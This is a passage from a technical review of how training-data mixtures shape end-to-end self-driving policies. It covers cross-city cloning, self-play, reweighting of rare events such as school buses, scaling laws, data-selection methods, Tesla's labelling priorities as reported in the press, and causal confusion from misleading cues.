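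Driving on the wrong side accounts for only part of that failure rate. In more than half of the failures, the car ran out of time without crashing or leaving the road. Cloning from so few scenes also works badly in the city where the policy was trained. In the opposite direction, a policy cloned in Boston reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenes, while one cloned in Singapore reached it in 55%. Moving between cities lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points, and most of the failures would have happened without the move.

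The Singapore policy's training data came from one city, so all of it showed driving on the same side of the road and none of it showed that the side could change. Adding Boston's recordings would supply that information, but it would also create the blend in the formula wherever the network could not distinguish the two cities.

### Driving without recorded drivers

Wang and colleagues improved their policy's driving in Boston without collecting any driving data there. Their method, NOMAD, uses self-play, in which copies of one policy share a simulated road and learn by trial and error. They built the simulation from Boston's lane map and basic facts such as speed limits and traffic density. Each car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road, and a further penalty kept the policy close to the cloned policy. The failure rate fell from 63.3%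 to 13.6%.

When the researchers ran self-play in Boston and tested the resulting system in Singapore, the new city, it did better than cloning alone but much worse than a system trained by self-play on Singapore's map. They concluded that improvements from self-play are largely specific to the city used in training.

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite. Their policies, developed at the software company Applied Intuition, learned from self-play alone, starting with random parameters and using recordings only for maps. One policy trained only on maps of American cities, where traffic keeps right. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, it scored 0.747 for realism, a measure of how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training maps included Singapore's. Safety scores in Singapore were also among the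 highest of any test location.

Each score averages about 100 scenes, so a difference of 0.001 means the two policies did about equally well. The test was also easier than real driving because the simulator supplies the map, including the legal direction of every lane, and the policy uses no cameras. A policy can follow these lane directions without any notion of left or right, but a camera-based system would first have to infer them from markings, signs and other cars.

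Self-play avoids the hidden-context problem because it rewards a policy for the results of its driving. Cloning rewards the policy for matching what recorded drivers did, even when they disagreed for reasons missing from its inputs. In self-play, a path through the middle of the lorry always ends in a collision and a penalty, so the policy learns to pass on one side or the other, regardless of whether 60% of some group of drivers passed on the left. Adding maps from another country doesn't introduce contradictory answers either, as long as the same rewards suit both countries.

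The two self-play studies still conflict. Wu and colleagues credit their result to varying the vehicles' dynamics and the reward weights during training. The difference in rewards may be a simpler explanation. TerraZero penalises driving against the lane's direction and rewards alignment with the lane, while NOMAD's reward covers only goals, collisions and road edges. In Boston, cars that all keep right will avoid each other, so "keep right" satisfies NOMAD's reward as well as "follow the lane" does. TerraZero's reward encourages the policy to use lane direction at every step. NOMAD also starts from a cloned policy and stays close to it, which preserves that policy's habits. None of this is proven, because the two studies differ in several other ways, including the number of maps.

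Self-play makes vehicles drive less like people. In a separate realism test on Waymo's data, TerraZero's simulated vehicles scored 0.740, behind the 0.766 of CAT-K, a model trained on recorded drivers, although they collided far less often (0.6% against 6%). Wang and colleagues found that a policy trained in Singapore by self-play alone almost always reached its goal but moved less like a person. They also acknowledge that a map contains little information about local conventions. A car that never learned how drivers in a city take turns at a narrow bridge may be safe as measured by its reward and still surprise the drivers behind it.

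### How a mixture can set the level of caution

A policy trained with rewards still depends on its training data if it can learn only from existing drives. This approach, called offline reinforcement learning, appeals to developers because it needs no new trial and error. Noguchi and Yamamoto studied how the choice of drives affects the result. They ran an imitation-trained planner in a photorealistic simulator based on nuScenes, adding random noise to its paths to produce a range of good and bad driving. They also recorded drives with randomly chosen paths. They then trained policies on different combinations of these drives, keeping the rewards the same, and tested them in ordinary scenes and in scenes with a sudden hazard.

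| Drives in the dataset | Route completed in ordinary scenes | Collisions in hazard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 40.7% | 45.0% |
| Heavier noise | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| Light and heavier noise | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| Random paths | 67.0% | 74.2% |
| Light noise and random paths | 72.0% | 74.7% |

The policy trained on light and heavier noise was much more cautious in the hazard scenes than the one trained on light noise and random paths. In a scene where a stationary vehicle blocked the lane, the more cautious policy stopped behind it and the other swerved around it. Training on light noise alone gave a collision rate of 45.0% and training on heavier noise alone gave 69.4%, but training on both gave 28.1%. An engineer could not have predicted this by averaging the two separate rates, because it is lower than either.

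Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that this happens because offline reinforcement learning estimates how good each action is from the drives in the dataset. In data full of absurd swerves, carrying straight on looks good by comparison, so the policy learns to keep going. In more uniform data, the same few actions repeatedly end in collisions, so the policy learns to avoid them and stop instead. This hypothesis doesn't obviously explain why adding heavier noise to light noise reduced collisions.

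The study used drives generated by noisy software, so it shows that a mixture of drives can determine how cautious a policy is, but not how a mixture of timid and impatient people would affect it. The hazard tests also used only 20 scenes. A policy described as "cautious" does not necessarily collide less often. A closely related policy, trained on the same light and heavier noise but with a weaker pull towards expert driving, collided in 51.1% of the ordinary scenes, compared with 35.8% for the bolder policy.

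### Rolling stops

A policy can learn habits that no engineer chose from the drivers in its training data, such as slowing down at a stop sign without stopping. Suppose 90% of the recorded drivers roll over the line at 6 km/h and 10% stop. A policy trained with squared error will cross at 5.4 km/h, the average of the recorded speeds. A policy that samples from the recorded behavior will roll through nine times in ten, and one that always takes the most probable action will never stop.

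A car that rolls through a stop sign may have been programmed to do so, rather than learning it from drivers. Tesla's 2022 recall over rolling stops concerned a setting that engineers had written and could remove. This is consistent with the dates, since Tesla moved its city driving to an end-to-end network only about two years later. The company's reported remarks in 2023 about how few drivers stop fully do concern learned behaviour, but they describe a difficulty with the recordings, not how often the trained network rolled through stop signs.

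The two causes need different repairs. Engineers can delete a setting, but a network that has copied its drivers has no corresponding line to delete. They can instead give full stops more weight in training, though in this example each would have to count more than nine times as much as a rolling stop before stopping became the most probable action. They can also reward stopping directly. TerraZero's simulator penalises a car that crosses the line without first staying below a set speed for a certain time, and this penalty does not depend on how human drivers behave.

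### Telling the policy where it is

If the problem is a hidden context, developers could reveal it by feeding the policy a region code, r, alongside the sensor data. The policy would then learn p(a|o,r), so recordings from Tokyo would no longer affect which side the car takes in Stuttgart, though it could still learn what a lorry looks like from both cities' recordings. This works at the lorry if the choice of side depends on the country. If drivers in every country split 60 to 40 because some of them are about to turn, the code makes no difference, and a planner trained with squared error still hits the lorry.

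A code can also be wrong or new. GEODRIVE-BENCH gives some idea of the risk, although it supplied rules in words and tested answers rather than driving. The correct rule raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall accuracy from 57.9% to 70.3%. A rule from the wrong country made the untuned models noticeably worse, because they followed it without checking it against the scene. Ma and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give the rule-based answers without being shown the rule, which raised its accuracy to 75.7%. Its training data covered the same six countries as the test, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in a country it hadn't seen.

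The context can also be a set of reward weights. During training, TerraZero's policy receives the current weights as an input, so engineers can later change its driving style by changing the weights, without retraining. Doing the same with human recordings would be harder, because they don't come with labels for traits such as the driver's impatience.

The alternative is to train one general model and tune a copy for each country. In *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) propose doing this with a reward model for each country, then tuning again for each type of vehicle. They argue that a single worldwide driving behaviour is neither likely nor desirable, because the right action depends on local law and custom. This is only a proposal, and because it tunes by country, Boston and Pittsburgh would have the same model.

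Tuning may not need much local data. In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) inferred from German motorway recordings what drivers seemed to be trying to achieve. They separated a shared pattern of driving from a set of local weights, then recalculated the weights with 1.33% of a Chinese dataset or 2.2% of an American one. In a sample Chinese scene, the tuned model's time to collision (how long until two vehicles would meet at their current speeds) differed from the recorded driver's by 0.95 seconds on average, compared with 3.43 seconds for a model trained on 30% of the Chinese data.

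That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the second model was also of a different type, a standard recurrent network. It is also unclear how much of the difference between the countries was cultural. Most of the German vehicles were travelling at 15 to 45 metres per second and most of the Chinese and American ones at under 25, which could reflect congestion at the recording sites as much as culture. Lu and colleagues tested only motorways, where far fewer customs can vary between drivers than at a city junction.

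Tuning a separate copy of the model for each country makes it easier to trace why a car did something unexpected. Engineers can run the general model and the tuned copy on the same scene, and if only the tuned copy misbehaves, the local tuning is the likely cause. But each country then needs its own set of tests, which engineers must repeat whenever the general model changes. And a copy tuned for Boston still learns from drivers who differ from one another, since some pass the lorry on the left and some on the right.

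## Rare situations and the weighting of the pool

When a school bus in the United States stops with its red lights flashing, drivers behind it must stop, and on most roads oncoming drivers must too. Most recorded drives don't include such a bus, a ladder lying in the road, a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a loose horse. But there are so many kinds of rare events that a large fleet meets some of them every day. Engineers call these events the long tail, after the shape of a chart that ranks situations from most to least common. Mistakes in the long tail can be serious. Waymo, for example, recalled its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses.

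### Five hundred clips in ten million

A pool of 10 million clips might include 500 that show a stopped school bus. Training adjusts the parameters in steps, each based on the average over a batch of, say, 1,024 clips. A batch contains an average of 1,024 × 500 / 10,000,000, or about 0.05, bus clips, so one appears about every 20 steps, and the other 1,023 clips in its batch dilute its effect. A full pass through the pool takes about 9,800 steps and includes each bus clip once.

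In the pooled objective, the buses have a mixture weight of 0.00005. A parameter change that reduces the average error on all other clips by a tenth of a millimetre will lower the total loss even if it adds 1.9 metres to the average error on buses. A large network may be able to fit the buses without increasing its error on other clips, so training doesn't always involve this trade-off. But at this weight, fitting the buses lowers the total loss very little.

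Developers can raise the weight of the bus clips by drawing them more often or multiplying their loss. If each one counts a hundred times, the 500 clips count as 50,000, about 0.5% of training, or five clips a step. The same tenth of a millimetre would then offset at most two centimetres of extra error on buses.

First, though, they have to find the clips. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), a study of what driving models forget during fine-tuning, gives each element of a scene a rarity score

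r(e) = log((N + α) / (nₑ + α))

where N is the number of images, nₑ is the number that contain element e, and α is a constant that avoids extreme values for elements that never occur. An image's score is the sum over its elements, with a correction so that a street full of ordinary objects doesn't come out as rare. If 9 million of 10 million images contain a car and 500 contain a school bus, the bus scores about 94 times as high as the car. A carnival float that appears in 500 images scores the same as the bus, so someone still has to decide which of them matters.

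### What the extra weight can cost

With the higher weight, the network trains on each bus clip about 100 times in the same 9,800 steps. It may then overfit, learning details of those 500 recordings, such as the particular streets, instead of what stopped school buses have in common. *M4World* (2026) describes a related problem in a model that generates driving video rather than planning a path. Its training data often held fewer than five clips of the rare object its developers wanted. They fine-tuned the model on equal parts rare and ordinary clips, but warn that adjusting all the parameters on so few examples can still make the output less varied and harder to control.

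The car may also start braking for other yellow vehicles. Suppose the network cannot distinguish a distant school bus from a large yellow van, and the pool contains 5,000 clips of drivers passing such vans. Before the reweighting, drivers stopped in 500 of these 5,500 cases, or 9%. Afterwards, the weighted share is 50,000 of 55,000, or 91%. A planner that takes the most probable action will now brake for every distant yellow van, then perhaps speed up again once the car is close enough to detect that there is no stop arm. Engineers could raise the weight of the van clips too, but they would first have to trace the problem to vans, even though they had not changed the van clips.

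Weighting up rare situations can also make ordinary driving worse. Weighting up one group of 500 clips a hundredfold takes only half a per cent of training away from everything else, but doing the same for 100 such groups takes a third. In *MindDrive* (2025), a driving policy improved through reinforcement learning in a simulator, but when training continued for too long, the share of routes it completed successfully fell from 55% to 45%. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it adapts to recent experience. The experiment varied the length of training, not the mixture, so it is only indirect evidence about reweighting.

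### What more data does for each manoeuvre

A developer could keep the weights unchanged and collect more data of every kind. A pool ten times as large would contain 5,000 school buses, still only 0.005% of the clips but with far more variety among them. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such growth in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained an end-to-end planner on NVIDIA's internal recordings from more than ten countries, doubling the amount of data repeatedly from 16 hours to 8,192. They measured error as the distance between the planned position and the driver's actual position after three seconds.

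They fitted the results with a scaling law, a formula that relates error to the amount of data:

error = ε + β · xᶜ

Here x is the number of hours, ε is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and the negative exponent c sets how quickly the rest of the error (the reducible error) shrinks. The exponent was −0.413 for lane keeping and −0.348 for lane changes, so each doubling of the data removes about 25% of the reducible error in lane keeping and 21% in lane changes. Turning followed a different formula, so its exponent isn't comparable. The last column below is calculated from the fitted curves at 16 and 8,192 hours.

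| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Error at 4,096 hours | Error at 8,192 hours | Approximate fall in error since 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.90 m | 0.88 m | 42% |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.79 m | 1.73 m | 41% |
| Lane changes | 3.0% | 1.58 m | 1.54 m | 30% |

Rarity alone doesn't explain these differences, since turning is almost as rare as changing lanes, yet it improved nearly as much as lane keeping. One reason may be that the planner had only a forward camera. In a test with 512 hours of data, adding left and right cameras reduced the error on turns and lane changes by 4 to 5%. The overall error barely changed because lane keeping makes up most of the data, so an engineer who looked only at the average would have seen almost no benefit from the side cameras.

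A larger network helped most with the rare manoeuvres. To match the smaller network's accuracy at 8,192 hours of data, it needed 64% less data for lane keeping, 68% less for turning and 78% less for lane changes. This is consistent with the smaller network fitting common manoeuvres at the expense of rare ones, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

More data therefore improves average performance, but each further improvement takes much more data than the last. Starting from 8,192 hours, Naumann and colleagues estimate that reducing error by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and reducing it by 5% would take 273,000, equivalent to one car driving day and night for 31 years. These figures are probably too low, because the formulas mostly underestimated the data required when the researchers checked them against their larger training sets.

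It is less clear how far these gains carry over to a moving car. In two simulated motorway scenarios, the distance the planner drove before leaving the road levelled off at around one kilometre after 256 hours of training data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), however, reports that closed-loop results improved with scale, and that the model should grow 1.5 times as fast as the dataset to make the best use of computing power. The two studies used different models and tests, and the motorway planner had learned from real camera images but was tested on simulated ones. Making the training images look more like the simulator's did not remove the plateau.

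The kind of data a developer adds matters as well as the amount. For example, the pooled motion datasets supplied turns that were scarce in nuScenes. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding rare scenarios improved a driving model more than adding randomly chosen ones.

### Common labels, rare reasons

A standard remedy for unbalanced data is to weight each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which this made driving worse. A network was trained to imitate drives produced by a rule-based program in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network chose a target speed from eight classes. Zero, meaning brake, was the most common class and so had the lowest weight, 0.29, while 16 metres per second had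 a weight of 4.76. When the researchers removed the weights, the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, rose from 82 to 85 out of 100.

They suspect that the braking class was the cause. Most of its frames may show the car waiting at a red light, but some show it stopping for a pedestrian, and the weighting reduced the influence of both. The network could then ignore short periods of braking with little effect on its training loss. School buses present the same problem, because stopping is common in the recordings but stopping for a school bus is rare.

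Zimmerlin and colleagues had more success with a filter based on change. They kept every frame in which the target speed changed by more than 0.1 metres per second or the direction of the path changed by more than half a degree, plus 14% of the remaining frames, which left 51% of the data. They made twice as many passes through this smaller dataset to keep the amount of training about the same. The score on a set of long, hidden test routes was 5.6, compared with 5.2 for the full dataset. Both scores are very low and the difference is small, but the discarded frames evidently added little.

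The expert's driving style had a much larger effect. By default, the expert slowed for pedestrians who were about to step out from behind a parked vehicle, because it could read everyone's position from the simulator, but the network's images showed only the parked vehicle. The researchers then adjusted the expert to brake later and more sharply, stopping about four metres from a pedestrian in plain view. Networks that learned from the adjusted expert hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, while the expert's own collision rate did not change. Giving the original clips more weight would probably not have solved the problem, because the reason for braking was often missing from the images.

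### Choosing the mix by testing

Two methods from 2026 use test results to choose the mixture, and both rely on an extended version of the NAVSIM score. This score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two comfort measures, multiplied by four further scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. A low value on any of those four therefore lowers the whole score.

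The first method, MOSAIC, comes from Dimlioglu and colleagues. In their larger experiment, it starts with a planner trained on 1,000 clips, a pool of 31,539 more, and a limit on how many to add. It divides the pool by city and ranks the clips within each city by the planner's score on them. In pilot runs, the researchers add some clips from one city, retrain the planner and measure the change. Two such runs per city are enough to fit a curve

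gain(n) = a · (1 − e^(−n/τ))

in which n is the number of added clips, a is the most that the city can contribute and τ determines how soon its clips stop helping. The method then repeatedly takes the next clip from whichever city offers the largest gain at that point.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that city A has a = 6 and τ = 300, while city B has a = 10 and τ = 2,000. A's first clip is worth about 6/300, or 0.02 points, and B's about 0.005. The method takes only A's clips until the next one is worth 0.005, after about 416 clips, and then takes roughly seven from B for each one from A. In the actual experiment, the method began with Boston and Singapore, moved on to Pittsburgh until that city's clips ran out, and left Las Vegas until last.

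With 4,000 added clips, MOSAIC scored 84.3 and random selection scored 80.4. MOSAIC needed only 18% as many clips to match the random result. Choosing clips for variety alone is simpler and gave much of the same advantage, scoring 83.6. Choosing the clips about which the planner was most uncertain scored 73.5, much worse than choosing at random. This casts doubt on the common practice of considering the model's uncertainty when deciding which footage to keep.

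The method also assumes that each city's contribution is independent, so that clips from Boston don't change the value of clips from Pittsburgh. If clips from both cities teach the same skill, the sum of the curves will overstate the gain. The pilot runs require extra computation. The paper is also inconsistent about the ranking. In one place, the highest-scoring clips go in first, but in the description of the test that ranks clips without dividing them by city, the lowest-scoring clips do.

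AutoScale, the method in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, comes from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and university researchers. It keeps the same 85,000 real scenes and chooses which synthetic scenes to add from a pool of more than 360,000. The pool's developers made the synthetic scenes by reconstructing the real ones in three dimensions, giving the car new paths through them and rendering what its cameras would have seen.

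AutoScale first turns each scene into a list of numbers that describes the road layout, the traffic and the car's path, and sorts the scenes into 64 clusters. It trains a planner on the real scenes alone and tests it on 20,000 synthetic scenes set aside for the purpose. Next, it looks for synthetic scenes that resemble the planner's failures, ranking each candidate by

priority = (1 + α) · (1 − s) · similarity

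where s is the planner's score on the test scene, from 0 to 1, and α is the predicted benefit of more data for that scene's cluster, also from 0 to 1. A complete failure in the most promising cluster thus counts ten times as much as a scene with a score of 0.8 in a cluster with no predicted benefit. The planner trains again with the chosen scenes. From the second round on, AutoScale also uses the earlier results to estimate how changing each cluster's share affects the scores, and adjusts the shares accordingly. Unlike MOSAIC, it allows data from one cluster to improve results in similar ones. The whole process takes five rounds.

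The researchers tested two planners on a benchmark of difficult scenes:

| Synthetic scenes added | TransFuser | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 27.5 |
| 237,000, unguided | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| 50,000, chosen by AutoScale | 31.5 | 32.4 |
| 100,000, chosen by AutoScale | 33.3 | 33.5 |

On ordinary scenes, the main benefit was a smaller dataset. DiffusionDrive scored 85.9 with either 237,000 unguided scenes or 100,000 chosen ones. With 50,000 scenes, not adjusting the cluster shares lowered the score only from 85.6 to 85.2. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only two planners and a limited number of rounds.

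The overall scores also hide a drop in one comfort measure. In the simulated part of the difficult benchmark, TransFuser's score on this measure fell from 70.6 with real data alone to 46.9 with AutoScale's 100,000 scenes, although it rose in the real part. Unguided synthetic data lowered the simulated score about as much, so the synthetic scenes are a likelier cause than the way AutoScale chose them. But AutoScale was unlikely to correct the drop, because the measure counts for only an eighth of the weighted average. Losing 24 points on it lowers the average by three points, which better results elsewhere can easily offset.

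The problem could be even worse for school buses. If none of the test scenes contains a stopped school bus, the planner's mistakes around buses don't affect its score. Neither method can then select bus clips for their effect on how the planner handles buses until an engineer adds such scenes to the test.

### Priorities set by people

Managers make many of these decisions when they choose what their annotators work on. If annotators label 10,000 clips a week and a manager has them take 2,000 of those from a district with 0.1% of the fleet's driving, the district gets 20% of the new labels, 200 times its share of the driving. If all the labelled clips enter training with equal weight, the manager has changed the training mixture without editing the training software.

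In July 2024, Business Insider reported that Tesla's annotators gave special attention to clips from Elon Musk's cars and from "VIP" drivers, including YouTubers who posted videos of the software. According to Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers*, the report drew on more than a dozen current and former employees, all but one anonymous. Several annotators described working on routes around Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter sites and a mansion Musk used to own. Three workers said that data from VIP drivers sometimes went into separate queues. Some employees defended the practice, saying that these drivers pushed the system to its limits, which would make their clips unusually informative. Electrek's summary includes no response from Tesla and no measurements of whether the cars drove better on the favoured routes.

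Later reporting by Reuters (2026) describes similar priorities. It relies on nine former Tesla data labellers and a former engineer, and Tesla did not respond to detailed questions. Four former employees said managers often launched projects in reaction to news reports or social media posts. One project on sun glare followed a video in which a passenger's watch reflected light into a camera and blinded it. Another, on railway crossings, followed news reports of cars failing to stop at them. Five said specific teams worked on school buses. Speeding also appeared regularly in the clips, but five employees said engineers and managers treated it as a low priority.

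Before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, its Utah labelling department doubled to about 300 people within six months and worked mainly on that launch, three employees told Reuters. One former employee said the company had trained the cars extensively for particular manoeuvres on particular streets, and that they could not be expected to cope elsewhere.

Two employees also recalled that, in the months before the launch, each software update improved some driving behaviours and made others worse. One said the average distance between driver interventions went up and down "like the stock market". Frequent changes in the mixture could produce that pattern, but so could changes to the network or to where people were using the software. To tell these causes apart, Tesla would have to retrain the same network with only the mixture changed and test both versions on the same roads.

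## Cues that fit the recordings but mislead on the road

Giving school-bus clips more weight makes a network train on them more often, but it doesn't determine which cues the network uses. If another car is already waiting behind the bus in most of the clips, a network could fit them by stopping for that car, and then drive past a bus with no car behind it. Researchers call this causal confusion, which means relying on a cue that accompanies the driver's action in the recordings but doesn't cause it.

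### A light that comes on when the driver brakes

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A camera films the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict the braking in these recordings from the light, which is easier to find than a pedestrian. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that waits for the light won't brake. The same network drives better if engineers cover the dashboard, even though it then has less information.

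Behaviour cloning estimates p(brake | light on), the share of frames with the light on in which the driver was braking, which is close to 1. The probability that matters on the road is p(brake | do(light on)), where "do" is causal inference notation meaning that someone switches the light on by hand. A driver wouldn't brake because of that, so this probability is no higher than the usual rate of braking.

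De Haan and colleagues used the dashboard only as an illustration. They ran their experiments on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They trained the same network on the same demonstrations with and without the expert's previous action as an extra cue. In the games, they printed this cue on the screen. In Pong, the network with the cue predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings more accurately than the network without it, but played far worse.

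| Game | Score without the cue | Score with the cue | Score with the cue and the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.0 | −4.0 | 11.6 |
| Enduro | 39.5 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| UpNDown | 80.9 | 24.8 | 66.3 |

The remedy is to test candidate causes by experiment. The researchers compressed each image into 30 numbers, any of which might be a cause of the expert's action, so there were 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible sets of causes. They trained one network while hiding a random selection of the numbers, so that it could play using any set. They then had it play using different sets and used linear regression to estimate how much each number raised or lowered the score. After 1,000 rounds, keeping only the helpful numbers recovered most of the lost performance in Pong and UpNDown, but less in Enduro. The control tasks needed only tens of rounds.

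Testing this method on driving would require a simulator, because the car would have to drive with wrong sets of causes as well as right ones. De Haan and colleagues also tried asking an expert what to do instead of letting the network play, but this didn't work in the Atari games. They left realistic driving for later work.

### Copying the last action

A car's current speed is a cue much like the symbol on the screen, because it shows what the driver has just been doing. Suppose a recording has ten frames a second and the car waits at a red light for 30 seconds. In 299 of the 300 frames, the driver's next action is to stay stopped. A network that learns "if the speed is zero, stay" is right 99.7% of the time without using the traffic light. If it trained with squared error, it would apply one three-hundredth of the throttle that drivers use to set off, which is too little to move the car.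 The speed stays at zero, so the car remains stopped after the light turns green.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, Santana and colleagues named this the inertia problem and measured it in the CARLA simulator. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a program that obeyed traffic rules and was given the location of everything in the simulation, so bad demonstrations can't explain the failures. With more data, more test drives failed because the car stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out. On most tasks, the policies trained on 10 hours did best. All the recordings came from one simulated town with less than three kilometres of road, so the extra hours added many more waits at red lights but little variety. The policies also reacted best to the vehicle models and colours that were most common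 in the recordings.

To reduce the problem, Codevilla and colleagues made the network predict the car's speed from the image as well as receive it as an input. This encourages the network to pick up visual features related to speed, such as free space and traffic lights. Although some cars still failed to set off, the success rate in a new town with new weather rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In ordinary traffic, it rose only from 54% to 56%.

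The results also depended on chance. Two policies trained on the same 10 hours with the same settings differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. One tended to run into the back of other vehicles, while the other often stopped for no reason and ran out of time. Codevilla and colleagues estimated from 12 training runs that success rates in traffic could change by up to 42%. So an engineer who removes a source, retrains once and sees different behaviour can't be sure the source was responsible.

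*Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (Hawke, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem on real roads, where a Wayve car could not start from a standstill when its network was given the car's current speed as an input.

### The same habit in newer planners

These experiments used networks that are small by current standards, but newer planners still depend heavily on the car's own motion. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes a test of a planner that also writes out its reasoning. On 120 American clips, removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The cameras had relatively more influence on sideways movement. Some of this dependence is justified, since a car travelling at 15 metres per second can't be stationary half a second later. But the ratio for forward movement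 was about 12 in another set of clips, with roadworks, dense pedestrian traffic and unusual vehicle behaviour, where one would hope the cameras mattered more.

Whether motion data misleads a planner seems to depend on how the planner was trained. In closed-loop tests in *DriveMLP* (2026), adding data on the car's own state lowered one cloned network's score from 61.3 to 54.8 and another's from 54.9 to 53.6. When the second network was trained with reinforcement learning instead, the same data raised its score from 78.8 to 90.4. A plausible reason is that a car that never sets off never reaches its goal, which greatly lowers its reward in reinforcement learning, whereas in cloning one missed start among 300 frames adds almost nothing to the training error.

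Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, blame the recorded paths as well as the inputs. Drivers drift from the centre of the lane for reasons that the cameras miss, and a network trained to reproduce each drift may link it to whatever else is in the image. The researchers therefore replaced the driver's path with the centre line of the lane wherever the two were close. They also trained the planner to choose a lane, and penalised paths that overlapped the predicted positions of other road users. They tested each addition in two kinds of simulated scenario:

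| Training | Open-loop path error | Success at merging | Success at overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.87 m | 16.5% | 13.3% |
| With centre lines | 0.78 m | 24.4% | 26.3% |
| With centre lines and lane choice | 0.75 m | 23.8% | 44.4% |
| With all three additions | 0.77 m | 35.0% | 73.3% |
| All three, without the imitation loss | 2.89 m | 31.3% | 35.6% |

The planner trained without the imitation loss strayed more than three times as far from the recorded paths as the imitation-only planner, but succeeded about twice as often. Across all 220 test routes, the full method succeeded on 48.6%, compared with 15.0% for VAD, an established planner with a similar design. The full method's comfort score was much lower than VAD's, at 12.4 against 46.0.

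It is less certain that the method works by reducing causal confusion. Huang and colleagues did not change individual cues to see how the planner responded, and a penalty for likely collisions would probably help even a planner that had learned no false cues. The method also depends on perceiving lanes and vehicles accurately, which is easier in a simulator than in heavy rain.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, examine individual cues by deleting one detected object at a time from a trained planner's internal representation and measuring how far the plan moves. They compare this with a physical estimate of whether the object could matter, based mainly on whether it is in the car's path or on course to hit the car. In SparseDrive, a published end-to-end planner, deleting objects that could matter moved the plan 9.5 times as far as deleting objects that could not. In some frames,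 however, deleting an irrelevant object moved the plan as far as deleting a real hazard. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard open-loop scores by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

The formula for the physical estimate in *CADET* gives a score of zero to a stationary object outside the car's path, such as a school bus stopped on the opposite side of the road. The audit could therefore flag a planner as confused for correctly stopping for the bus.

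### Cues that mixing creates

Combining data sources adds cues, because anything that distinguishes the sources can predict how their drivers behave. Suppose a developer recorded city A only with an older, grainy camera and city B only with a newer one. At red lights, drivers turned right in 80% of the clips from A and always waited in B. Grain then predicts turning exactly as well as the city does, and it is present in every frame, unlike a street sign that identifies the city. If the developer later fits the newer camera to cars in A, the cars may stop turning right on red, and an engineer might look for a fault in the camera.

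To isolate the effect of the camera, the engineer would have to hold it fixed and average over both cities:

p(turn | do(camera)) = Σ p(city) · p(turn | camera, city)

Nobody drove in city B with the older camera, so the term for city B has no data for that camera. The clips can't show whether drivers turned because of the city or because of the grain, no matter how many the pool contains. A person knows the answer from common sense, but the training program has only the clips. Guo and colleagues argue more generally that statistics alone can't separate a false cue from the true cause if the two appear together everywhere in the data.

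Swapping some cameras between the cities would supply the missing combinations. With 10,000 clips from each city using its usual camera and 500 using the other city's, the engineer could calculate every term. But the camera would still match the city in 10,000 of every 10,500 clips, or about 95%, so a network would lose little by relying on it. Each swapped clip would need 20 times the weight of an ordinary clip to remove the correlation between camera and city.

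This example is an inference, and the closest experimental support for it comes from robot arms. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) argues that policies learn shortcuts when each dataset in a pool has little variety and the datasets differ greatly from one another. A developer who records each city with a different type of car creates similar conditions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), also about robots, adds that more data reduces the problem only if it introduces the relevant variation. In driving, the clustering by dataset in the basic version of HEAT shows that information about the source was available to the planner, but HEAT's developers did not test whether the planner used it to choose between local driving habits.

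In one driving project, the network learned to use a cue created by the way engineers made the data. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a simulator built from real recordings. When the simulated car left the recorded path, software warped the images to imitate the new viewpoint, which distorted anything that rose above the road surface. There was less distortion the closer the car stayed to the human driver's path, and the network learned to steer in a way that reduced it. The network scored well in the simulator but drove poorly on real roads, where this distortion was absent.

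Pools that mix real and synthetic scenes could create a similar problem. If most of the dangerous scenes in a pool are synthetic, small rendering flaws will correlate with danger, and a network that relies on those flaws may react too weakly to the same danger in a real image. This is also an inference, but engineers could test it by rendering ordinary scenes with the same software and checking whether the planner becomes more cautious.

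### Taking pedestrians out of the picture

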